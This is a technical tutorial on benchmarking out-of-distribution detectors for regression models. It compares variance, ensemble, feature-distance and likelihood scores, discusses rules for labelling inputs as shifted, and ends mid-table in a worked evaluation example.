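# How to benchmark out-of-distribution detectors on regression tasks

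## What a detector has to work with when the model predicts a number

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. Models tend to be accurate on inputs that resemble their training data but can be badly wrong on others, often with no outward sign, so engineers add a second component to flag unfamiliar inputs. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) studied classifiers for images, text and speech. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper coined the field's name and showed how to test detectors by reusing existing datasets as the unfamiliar inputs.

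Regression models predict a number, such as an age, the volume of a heart chamber or tomorrow's humidity. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) describes OOD detection for regression as "severely underexplored", even though most prediction problems in scientific computing are regression problems. Part of the difficulty is that a regression model gives a detector much less information than a classifier does.

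### The parts of a benchmark

The predictor might be, for example, a neural network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. Its larger part, the backbone, turns the photograph into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that summarize the image. A small final part, the head, turns the feature vector into a single number, such as 34.2 years. The detector gives each photograph $x$ a score $S(x)$, where a higher score means the photograph is less like the training photographs, and flags the photograph when the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$.

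Testing the detector requires two sets of images. The in-distribution (ID) test set contains held-out faces from the same source as the training faces. The OOD test set contains images that the benchmark's designer labels as shifted. Landscapes would be an easy choice, and children's faces would be harder if the training set had only adults. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for image classifiers, tried the easy version on an age predictor, using textures and scenes. However, the predictor internally scores 101 separate ages, so a detector can still use it like a classifier.

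The usual summary of the result is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn landscape has a higher score than a randomly drawn face. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a detector that ranks every landscape above every face reaches 1. The AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It also doesn't depend on which set is treated as the "positive" class, because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves the probability unchanged.

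FPR95 does depend on that choice. It is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that gives a 95% detection rate, and papers differ on what counts as a detection. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive. If the threshold that catches 950 of 1,000 landscapes also flags 300 of 1,000 faces, their FPR95 is 30%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of landscapes accepted at the threshold that accepts 950 of the faces. For the same detector, that might be 120 landscapes, or 12%.

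Neither convention helps much in setting a threshold for real use, because nobody has the strange inputs in advance. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) computes the score on familiar validation images and sets the threshold at the 95% quantile, so about 5% of familiar inputs will be flagged. Raonić and colleagues use a likelihood as the score and flag any input whose likelihood is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a few dozen samples from the training distribution. If those likelihoods were normally distributed, the rule would flag about 7% of familiar inputs.

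### Why the classifier scores do not carry over

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ raw outputs, or logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel use a classifier's largest class probability as their score, with a low value suggesting an unfamiliar input. The value is misleading on its own. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91% on average. But most real digits scored even higher, so ranking inputs by this probability separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

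Another common score, the energy, keeps the size of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar and an unfamiliar image have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which are hard to tell apart, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The idea is still in use: *TriScore* (2026) computes the energy after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar data, since some classes have large logits whatever the image. A further family of detectors works on the feature vector $g(x)$. These measure how far it lies from the nearest class mean $m_k$, with a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to account for the spread of the features:

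$$\min_k \; (g(x)-m_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (g(x)-m_k)$$

The age network has a single output, so $K=1$. The softmax is then $e^{f}/e^{f}=1$ for every image, and the largest probability can't be used to rank images. The energy becomes $-f(x)$, the negative of the predicted age. A detector that used it would rank newborns as the most unusual inputs and centenarians as the most familiar, whatever the training set contained. The nearest class mean has no direct equivalent because there are no classes. One could use a single mean for all the training faces, which is workable but crude, or divide the ages into bands, which makes the score depend on where the bands are cut.

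Most classifier scores have the same problem. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists some twenty, and most of their formulas take a sum or a maximum over classes. A few use only the feature vector. One of these reconstructs the vector from the main directions in which features vary, then measures the reconstruction error as a share of the vector's length. Such a formula doesn't involve classes, so it would apply unchanged to a regression backbone.

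A classifier outputs $K-1$ other numbers along with its answer, and these bear on how strongly the evidence supports that answer. The age network outputs only an age, so if it returns 34.2 for both a face and a mountain, a detector that sees only the output cannot distinguish them.

### Noise in the outcome and ignorance in the model

An age prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the outcome. Some fifty-year-olds look forty, so a face does not determine an exact age, even with unlimited training photographs. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. A network trained only on adults can only guess at a newborn's age, but training it on photographs of newborns would fix this.

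An OOD benchmark tests whether a score can identify inputs unlike the training data. A score that tracks only noise in the target can measure that noise accurately and still fail the benchmark. It would flag a blurred photograph of an ordinary adult, which the benchmark counts as a false alarm, and perhaps pass a sharp photograph of a mountain. Classifiers have the same problem. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, note that the largest class probability mostly estimates noise in the labels, so it reflects how close an input lies to the border between classes. They are surprised that it detects OOD images as well as it does.

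### Scores from the predictions

The most direct way to get more out of a regression network is to add a second output. The network then predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian, which for one training pair $(x,y)$ is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The score is the predicted variance, $S(x)=\sigma^2(x)$. For a group of similar training faces, this loss is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals their average squared error, so the variance comes to reflect how noisy the outcome is for faces like those in the training set. The loss does not constrain the variance where there are no training faces. Gustafsson and colleagues therefore class Gaussian outputs as capturing noise but not ignorance. The same is true of quantile regression, where the network predicts the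 ends of an interval and the interval's width can act as the score.

Disagreement within an ensemble goes after the ignorance. One trains $M$ networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how far apart their predictions are:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(\mu_i(x)-\bar\mu(x)\right)^2, \qquad \bar\mu(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i(x)$$

All the members fit the training faces, so they roughly agree on those, but they extrapolate differently to a newborn or a mountain. Gustafsson and colleagues use five members. If the members also predict variances, the total variance of the ensemble is the disagreement above plus the average of the $\sigma_i^2(x)$, so it includes the noise again. "Ensemble variance" can mean either quantity, so anyone reporting a benchmark has to specify which one they used.

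The ensemble members may not disagree, since they share their data and usually their architecture, and can all be wrong in the same direction. In *Out-of-distribution detection for regression tasks*, Pequignot and colleagues (2020) use a training objective that rewards diversity among the predictors. But they must first choose an OOD distribution on which the predictors should differ, so they make an assumption about the strange inputs before testing begins.

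Monte Carlo dropout is a cheaper way to a similar quantity. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Leaving it on at test time and running the same photograph through $T$ times gives predictions $f_1(x),\dots,f_T(x)$, and the score is their variance:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(f_t(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the runs. Raonić and colleagues group it with the measures of epistemic uncertainty, since the random passes approximate Bayesian inference over the network's weights. It responds to unfamiliar inputs, in principle. Gustafsson and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark and remark that approximate Bayesian methods have found it hard to beat plain ensembling.

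### Scores from the features

The backbone's feature vectors offer a way around the single output. Collect the vectors of all the training faces, fit a Gaussian mixture to them (a weighted sum of $C$ bell-shaped clouds), and give a high score to any input whose vector falls where the mixture is thin:

$$S(x) = -\log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}\!\left(g(x);\, m_c, \Sigma_c\right)$$

Here $\pi_c$, $m_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the weight, mean and covariance of cloud $c$. Pleiss and co-authors applied this approach to regression in 2020. With a classifier, the natural number of clouds is one per class, and *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm*, from the open-source detector library PyTorch-OOD, uses that number. In regression, someone has to choose the number, and Gustafsson and colleagues used four clouds for every dataset.

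A still plainer score averages the distance $d$ from the input's feature vector to its $k$ nearest neighbours $x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(k)}$ among the training images:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d\!\left(g(x), g(x_{(j)})\right)$$

Gustafsson et al. and Kuan and Mueller both use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, and both report results with $k=10$. Neighbour distance and mixture density both roughly estimate how densely the training data fill the region around the input, so both respond to unfamiliarity. Neither formula includes noise in the outcome, which can affect the scores only through what the backbone learned.

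The evidence for feature scores is encouraging, but much of it comes from classifiers. Kuan and Mueller trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the OOD set. The largest class probability reached an AUROC of 0.74 and neighbour distance 0.95. On a harder pair, two collections of small colour photographs, the two scores performed almost equally, at 0.79 and 0.80. Kuan and Mueller suggest that neighbour distance works because training on class labels pulls familiar images into tight clusters, one per class, and unfamiliar images land outside them. This is a reason for caution in regression, because a network trained on ages has no classes to cluster by. Its training also doesn't require the backbone to keep details that don't help predict age, so two images that differ greatly in those details could have similar feature vectors. Regression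 benchmarks need to test whether neighbour distance works as well under those conditions.

### Scores from a second model

One can also leave the predictor out of it and model the inputs directly. A generative model learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training photographs, and the score is

$$S(x) = -\log p(x)$$

In principle, a density over the inputs is the most direct measure of "unlike the training data". But Gustafsson and colleagues note that a density over whole images is hard to learn, so they use densities over features instead. Kuan and Mueller add that a generative model is awkward to tune for this purpose without labelled OOD examples. The score also ignores the task. A network that predicts age and a network that predicts body weight from the same photographs would get the same flags, even if only one of them copes well with a change of lighting.

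Raonić and colleagues bring the task back in by scoring the input together with the prediction $\hat y = f(x)$:

$$S(x) = -\log p(x,\hat y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(\hat y \mid x)$$

The first term is the input likelihood again. The second grows when the prediction is one that the training pairs make implausible for this input, such as an age of 70 for a child's face. To estimate the joint density they train a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by small steps. Following those steps as a differential equation, from an observed pair back to noise, yields the pair's log-likelihood. Their argument that the score should track the predictor's error runs through an approximate bound,

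$$\log \ell \;\le\; \alpha \log \varepsilon - \log p(x,\hat y) + O(\varepsilon^{\beta})$$

where $\ell$ is the error on this input, $\varepsilon$ the average error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ positive constants. They present it as a heuristic, and their case for the method rests on experiments, mainly in physics simulation and weather.

The joint score reflects both noise and ignorance. Suppose the outcomes for a given face follow a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the predictor returns the mean. Then $-\log p(\hat y \mid x)$ equals $\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so a noisier outcome raises the score even for an ordinary face. It is unclear how much this matters when the outcome is a single number, because the input term adds up contributions from thousands of pixels and may be much larger than the prediction term. The balance is different in several of the tasks that Raonić and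 colleagues study, where the outputs are whole fields.

### What each score needs

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the classification literature, divide detectors by whether they need control over the model's training. A detector that works on a finished predictor is post-hoc. For regression the demands look like this, taking as the starting point an ordinary network that outputs one number and learned by minimising squared error:

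| Score | What one must add | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | A second output, and retraining with the Gaussian loss | One pass through the network |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several separately trained networks | One pass per network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Dropout during training, so retraining if the network had none | Many passes through one network |
| Mixture density of features | A mixture fitted to the training features | One pass and a density formula |
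| Distance to nearest neighbours | The stored features of the training set | One pass and a neighbour search |
| Input likelihood | A generative model of the inputs | An evaluation of the generative model |
| Joint likelihood | A generative model of inputs and outcomes together | One pass and an evaluation of the generative model |

Neighbour search can need much more storage than a Gaussian mixture because it keeps the feature vector of every training image. In the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, each vector has 512 entries and the largest training set has 20,614 images, so neighbour search stores about 10.6 million numbers, while a mixture of four Gaussians stores roughly half a million. Stored features also carry information about the people in the training photographs, and Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors of this type are vulnerable to privacy attacks.

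The middle column matters more for a benchmark. Only the two feature scores and the two likelihoods can run on the ordinary network unmodified. Comparing neighbour distances from that network with predicted variances from one retrained under the Gaussian loss changes both the predictor and the detector, so either could explain a difference in the results. Gustafsson and colleagues avoid this by computing predicted variance, mixture density and neighbour distance on Gaussian networks with the same design and training, and by comparing ensemble disagreement with a mixture score averaged over an ensemble of the same kind.

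## What counts as a shifted input

A benchmark designer has to label every test input as ID or OOD before scoring a detector. Researchers use at least three rules for this. The rules can give different labels to even very simple inputs, so a detector with the same scores can look good under one rule and poor under another.

### Three rules for the label

The density rule uses only the inputs. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the training inputs, an input counts as OOD when $p(x)<\tau$ for some small threshold $\tau$. A stricter version counts an input as OOD only if it lies outside the support of $p$, the region where training inputs can occur. If the training faces all belong to adults under 100, a newborn's face is outside the support. A 97-year-old's face is inside the support but in a low-density region, so it may count as OOD under the first version but not under the stricter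 one.

Whether an input falls below a density threshold depends on the coordinates used to record it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, so that every input has density 1. If we record $z=x^2$ instead of $x$, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{z})$, which is 5 at $x=0.1$ and about 0.56 at $x=0.9$. The data are the same, but the first input now has nine times the density of the second. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to density-based detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that the relevant quantity is the probability that $x$ came from some other distribution, which by Bayes' rule depends on the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$. This ratio doesn't change with the coordinates, but computing it requires specifying the OOD distribution.

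To illustrate the problem, they draw ID inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true ID density ranks inputs by $|x|$ and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong density model, with its mean far below 0, ranks inputs by $x$ and reaches 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions.

Zhang and colleagues remark that existing work, even the theoretical papers, lacks a formal definition of OOD data, and they propose one that uses the outcome $y$ as well as the input. A test distribution is OOD if, for every share $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region $D$ of input-outcome pairs such that

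$$\int_D p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \int_D p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } \varepsilon>0$$

This means that for any share of the test data short of all of it, some region contains that share and none of the training data. The paper's regression example is a model that predicts how positive a film review is. A sentence about something other than films is OOD for that model.

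This joint rule is very strict. Two normal distributions overlap everywhere, so neither is ever OOD relative to the other, even with means 100 standard deviations apart. If the training set is all faces, a test set of half faces and half landscapes doesn't count as OOD either, because at most half of it lies outside the region the training faces occupy. The rule also applies only to whole distributions, so a benchmark with a mixed test set needs another way to label individual inputs. Even inputs that are clearly OOD can be hard to detect. When Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors on their age predictor, using textures and scenes as the OOD inputs, the AUROCs were between 0.40 and 0.64.

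The error rule drops the training distribution and asks whether the predictor $f$ gets the input wrong:

$$|y-f(x)|>t$$

Here $t$ is a tolerance in the units of the outcome, such as five years if the model predicts age. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) takes this approach for classifiers, where the target is any example that the deployed model can't predict correctly, whatever the cause. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin and colleagues, 2023) calls the task "out-of-model-scope detection". Neither paper needs a tolerance because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but in regression someone has to choose one.

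### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

The joint distribution factors as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change. If only $p(x)$ changes, the shift is called covariate shift. In predicting age from face photos, for example, the faces would differ from those in training, but the distribution of ages for a given face would stay the same. A change in $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and target, is usually called concept shift.

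The range of outcomes is not a third factor, because

$$p(y)=\int p(y\mid x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

so it can't change unless one of the other two does. Adding children to a test set of adults brings in new ages along with new faces, and a detector has something to work with. Now take a model that predicts house prices from floor area and location. If all prices rise by 30%, the outcomes move into a new range while the houses stay the same.

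No detector that uses only the input can detect the price rise. Its score $S(x)$ is a function of $x$, so if the test and training inputs have the same distribution, their scores do too. The AUROC is then exactly 0.5, and any threshold flags the same share of both sets, however large the predictor's errors are. The same is true of the joint likelihood score $-\log p(x,\hat y)$, because $\hat y=f(x)$ is computed from $x$ and adds no information about the true outcome. A benchmark that includes such cases tests for a change that only new outcome data can reveal. When the relation and the inputs change together, a detector may raise an alarm, but only because the inputs changed.

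### New classes and new styles

Benchmarks for classifiers usually use a simpler split. Zhang and colleagues count an image as OOD if it shows an unfamiliar class. An image of a familiar class in a new style, such as a blurred dog, stays ID, because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call it unknown. But under the joint rule, a drawing of a dog is OOD if the training set has no drawings. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, redrawn and resampled images to the ID side of their largest benchmark, the AUROC of most detectors on the harder OOD sets fell by more than 10%.

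Separating new classes from familiar ones requires a list of classes, which regression doesn't have. A classifier for cats and dogs can't output "airplane", so it will always be wrong on an image from an unfamiliar class. An age predictor trained on photos of adults can output 6 for a six-year-old, and might be right, because 6 is on the same scale as the training ages. A landscape photo has no age, so it doesn't count as a new outcome value.

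New styles are also hard to separate from new outcomes. A blurred photo of a dog keeps the label "dog", but enlarging a heart scan by 10% in each direction makes the chamber look about 33% larger by volume. One could describe the result as the same heart in a new style or as a heart with a new outcome, and there is no class label to decide between the two.

### The rules on one-dimensional cases

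Suppose the predictor is a least-squares line fitted to 100 training pairs. The inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and each outcome $y$ is $2x+1$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The tolerance is 0.5.

Now query it at $x=5$. This is far outside the training range, so the density rule labels it OOD, and so does the joint rule for a test set concentrated there. The standard error of the fitted line at $x$ is

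$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

which comes to about 0.16 at $x=5$. The true mean is 11 and the prediction is nearly always within tolerance, so under the error rule the input isn't OOD. Zhang and colleagues justify their definition by saying that a model can't make a prediction for inputs outside its reference distribution. For this model that is false. It would be true of a regression tree fitted to the same data, which predicts roughly 3 for everything beyond the right-hand edge and would miss by about 8.

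Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't measure OOD-ness, because it shrinks as ID data accumulate even though OOD inputs still exist. In the same case as above, with 10,000 pairs, the standard error at $x=5$ falls to about 0.016, and an ensemble of fitted lines would agree closely there. This agreement is a failure under the density rule, but it is correct under the error rule if the true function stays linear. If the true function flattens after $x=1$, the lines will agree just as closely, but their predictions at $x=5$ will all be wrong.

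If we next remove the training inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 and query at 0.5, the point is OOD under the density and joint rules, though a check of the minimum and maximum would not flag it. A single Gaussian fitted to the inputs peaks at about 0.5, so a detector that uses one would rate the point as the most familiar input. Under the error rule, the label depends on the true function in the gap. The prediction is accurate if the function continues as a line, but off by 1 if it has a spike of height 1 at 0.5. The training data are identical in both cases, so every detector must give the point the same score, and an error-based benchmark will count that score as wrong in one of them.

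For a familiar input with a very noisy outcome, restore the gap and raise the noise to a standard deviation of 1 for inputs above 0.8. An input of 0.9 is ordinary by the density and joint rules. But even a predictor that returns the exact mean will miss by more than 0.5 about 62% of the time. Two identical inputs can then receive different labels by luck. The expected squared error splits into two parts,

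$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-f(x))^2\mid x\right]=(f^*(x)-f(x))^2+\sigma^2(x)$$

where $f^*(x)$ is the true mean outcome and $\sigma^2(x)$ the variance of the noise. A designer could base the label on the first part alone, which removes the luck. That requires knowing $f^*$, and outside simulations one rarely does.

| Case | Density rule | Joint rule | Error rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear truth, query at 5 | OOD | OOD | ID for the line, OOD for the tree |
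| Gap in the training range | OOD | OOD | Depends on the truth inside the gap |
| Familiar input, noisy outcome | ID | ID | OOD in about 62% of draws |
| Same inputs, new relation | ID | OOD if old and new outcomes never overlap | OOD where the prediction now misses by more than the tolerance |

A predictor can also fail on familiar inputs with no noise. Raonić and colleagues give an example with 5,000 inputs spread evenly over $[-1,1]$. The outcome is a slow sine wave to the left of zero and a very fast one, $\sin(25\pi x)$, to the right. Their small network fits the left half well but predicts roughly the average on the right, because it lacks the capacity to fit the fast oscillations. The density rule treats both halves the same. The error rule would label much of the right half OOD, even though half the training data came from there.

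### An error-based benchmark for regression

Raonić and colleagues have built the most developed regression benchmark of this kind, around the joint likelihood score. The previous section gave their approximate bound on the error in terms of that likelihood. Its derivation starts from a predictor whose average loss $\varepsilon$ on the training distribution is very small. By Chebyshev's inequality, the loss on a random pair exceeds $\varepsilon^\alpha$ with probability at most $\varepsilon^{1-\alpha}$, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, at most one pair in ten has a loss above 0.1. If the density $p(x,y)$ is at most 1, it follows that

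$$\ell \le \frac{\varepsilon^\alpha}{p(x,y)}$$

with at least the same probability. Taking logarithms, and assuming that the log-density changes smoothly with $y$ so that the prediction can stand in for the true outcome, gives the bound.

The argument has serious gaps. The probability is over draws from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover the shifted inputs for which the score is needed. The argument also assumes that the density is at most 1, but densities often exceed 1. The two wave-equation samples that Raonić and colleagues print have log-likelihoods of 19.78 and 16.12, so their densities are far above 1. Where the density is at most 1, the Chebyshev step already gives $\ell\le\varepsilon^\alpha$, which is tighter than the bound that includes the likelihood. The derivation therefore gives no reason to include the likelihood, so support for using it has to come from the experiments.

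These combine the flagging threshold from the previous section, 1.5 standard deviations below the median log-likelihood, with a second line for the error. An error counts as large when it exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on the same training-distribution samples (32 of them in the wave experiment). Together the two lines divide a plot of error against likelihood into four quadrants:

| | Small error | Large error |
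|---|---|---|
| Passed as ID | Quadrant IV: good prediction accepted | Quadrant I: failure missed |
| Flagged as OOD | Quadrant III: needless alarm | Quadrant II: failure caught |

Raonić and colleagues treat quadrant I as the dangerous one and accept some needless alarms to keep it small. The layout is useful regardless of the score's merits because it separates the detector's decision from the predictor's error.

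In the wave experiment, a network predicts how a wave field will look after a fixed time, given its starting shape. The starting shapes are random sums of sine waves, set by the number of waves in each direction, $K$, and the rate $r$ at which the finer ones fade. Training uses 1,000 shapes with $K$ from 20 to 28 and $r$ from 0.75 to 0.85. The test ranges are wider, 16 to 32 and 0.675 to 0.925, so about a fifth of the test shapes fall inside both training ranges. Under the joint rule, this test distribution isn't OOD. With the likelihood as the score, 85.5% of the test samples fall in the two correct quadrants, 4.0% are missed failures and 10.5% are needless alarms. These figures sum to 100%, so the paper's "false positive rate" is a share of all test samples and can't be compared with FPR95.

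The results depend on the error tolerance. Moving it from the 95th to the 75th percentile, with the same detector and threshold, raises missed failures from 4.0% to 13.3%.

Raonić and colleagues compare the likelihood with several other scores computed from the same diffusion model of inputs and outcomes together. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates large errors from small ones:

| Task | Accuracy, joint likelihood | AUROC, joint likelihood | Best AUROC among the other joint scores |
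|---|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.855 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| Fluid flow, trained on one family | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, trained on a mixture | 0.947 | 0.992 | 0.918 |
| Humidity forecast | 0.956 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.743 | 0.808 | 0.808 |

The last task classifies pixels, so it isn't regression in the usual sense. The likelihood is clearly ahead only on the fluid-flow mixture. It also beat Monte Carlo dropout on the wave task, 0.955 to 0.642, in a comparison that used a predictor retrained with dropout. But dropout did worse with 32 passes (0.526) than with 2, which is odd for a variance estimate and suggests a weak baseline.

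The fluid-flow mixture shows that the rules can disagree widely on real regression data. The predictor trained on three families of flows, one of which, built from sine waves, it never learned well. Raonić and colleagues therefore left that family out when they set the two lines, and they count it as a success that the likelihood flags it. In their printed examples, a sine-wave flow with an error of 0.451 is flagged, while a flow from a family absent from training passes with an error of 0.012. A benchmark that labels inputs by their source would mark both decisions wrong.

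This matters for one of the paper's main claims, that the input likelihood $p(x)$ alone "completely" fails as a score. On the mixture, its accuracy is 0.404, against 0.947 for the joint likelihood. But the input likelihood is highest for the sine-wave flows, which is reasonable under the density rule because those flows belonged to the training data. The experiment is good evidence that input likelihood predicts error badly on this task, but much weaker evidence that it fails to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

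### Harmful and harmless shift

Unfamiliar inputs may be acceptable in a deployed system if its predictions stay good. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can distinguish these inputs from ones that make predictions worse. Prior-fitted networks (PFNs) are models for tabular data that take a labelled table and new rows as input, then predict the new rows' labels without further training. The study uses two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. All the tasks are classification, and the detectors assess batches of 128 rows instead of single inputs.

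Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if accuracy drops by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and benign otherwise. This threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sampling error, and matches $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/N}$ with $\delta=0.05$ and $N=1{,}280$ test rows. It is therefore the smallest drop they can reliably distinguish from chance, and doesn't reflect how much loss a user could tolerate. With ten times as many rows, the threshold would fall to about 1.5 points, and four of their seven benign shifts would count as harmful. A regression benchmark that classifies shifts this way should base its threshold on how much loss is acceptable in the application.

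The CALD detector briefly fine-tunes the final part of the network so that the network's predictions stay correct on a labelled set of familiar rows but change on the new batch. These goals conflict if the new batch is also familiar, which keeps the loss on the labelled rows high, but they interfere less if it is unfamiliar, so the loss falls. CALD flags the batch when this loss is in the lowest 5% of the losses that familiar batches produce.

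With the better of the two networks on each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of batches for six of the seven harmful shifts. It raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four of the seven benign shifts. On a bank-marketing dataset, where accuracy drops by 4.4 points, it raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also chose CALD's learning rates using known shifted data, though they report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

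The results for the simpler detectors are more useful for benchmark design. Distance to nearest neighbours flagged at least 95% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts, so it would look excellent in a benchmark that included only those. It also flagged every batch on five of the seven benign shifts. In a dataset on adult incomes, the shift improved accuracy by 9.4 points, but 12 of the 15 baselines still flagged every batch. The density rule would count those flags as detections of a real change.

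Nguyen and colleagues explain why a detector based on features can't match harm perfectly. The drop in accuracy depends only on how many inputs move into the region where the model makes mistakes, while features respond to movement anywhere. The argument carries over to regression if one replaces the region of mistakes with the expected loss at each input, $r(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,f(x))\mid x]$. When only the inputs shift, from a density $p_0$ to $p_1$, the average loss changes by

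$$\int r(x)\,\bigl(p_1(x)-p_0(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

If inputs move between places where $r$ has the same value, the integral is zero no matter how far they move. The line queried at $x=5$ is close to this case. It is unknown whether CALD would work for regression, because it needs a prediction to contradict, and it isn't obvious what contradicting a prediction means when every prediction is a number that can be slightly off.

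### Choosing between the labels

The argument for error-based labels is that people deploy detectors to avoid acting on bad predictions. Guérin and colleagues report from experiments on popular datasets that good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OOD labels doesn't identify the one best at catching errors.

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a trained classifier measure the wrong thing even when the goal is to spot inputs from another distribution. Feature distances can fail because, as the previous section explained, training doesn't push a network to keep details irrelevant to its task. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-distance detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the features for cats and dogs overlapped. Output uncertainty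 is also unreliable, because ambiguous inputs can be ID. Photographs that contain several labelled objects are one example, and detectors separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Both findings come from classifiers, but an age predictor can lose detail in the same way. If this loss causes a detector to miss an unfamiliar face, a source-based benchmark would penalise the detector, but an error-based one might not, because the predicted age could still be right.

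Error-based labels make detectors hard to compare because the labels depend on the predictor. At $x=5$ the same input was ID for the line and OOD for the tree. If one research group tests its detector on a network with large errors on 300 of 1,000 inputs and another uses a better network with 50, the two AUROCs measure performance on different tasks, and the 50 remaining failures may be the hardest to detect. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to a classification benchmark that groups OOD images by difficulty separately for each classifier and detector, since two detectors are then tested on different images in the "same" group. Joint likelihoods from different predictors aren't comparable either. When Raonić and colleagues swapped in other network designs, one of them had both higher likelihoods and higher errors than the others.

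The error rule also has a practical problem specific to regression. It needs a true outcome, but inputs such as landscapes have no true age to compare with the prediction, so they can be labeled only by their source.

On this evidence, a regression benchmark should record a source label for each test input and, where a true outcome exists, the predictor's error. The label should be fixed before anyone trains a predictor, so that every detector and every predictor is tested on the same ID and OOD sets. Readers can then define the four quadrants with any error tolerance they care about, as long as it is a fixed amount in the outcome's own units. A percentile of the predictor's own errors, as in the wave experiment, gives a poor predictor a lenient standard, because about 5% of its predictions on familiar inputs will count as failures however large its errors are. A benchmark can also avoid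 a tolerance by plotting the continuous error against the share of inputs answered.

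## How to measure detection quality when the outcome is continuous

A test set that records each input's source and the predictor's error can be used to test a detector in two ways. The first test measures how well the detector's score separates OOD inputs from ID inputs. The second measures whether the remaining predictions are more accurate when the system declines to answer on high-scoring inputs, which is called selective prediction. The two tests can rank the same detectors in opposite orders, even on a very small test set.

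### Eight inputs and two detectors

Suppose a test set has four ID inputs, on which the predictor's absolute errors are 1, 1, 2 and 4, and four OOD inputs with errors of 1, 2, 8 and 9. The units could be years of age. Detectors A and B score the same inputs for the same predictor, so only the order differs:

| Place (lowest score first) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
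| A: source | ID | ID | ID | ID | OOD | OOD | OOD | OOD |
| A: error | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| B: source | ID | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | ID | OOD | OOD |
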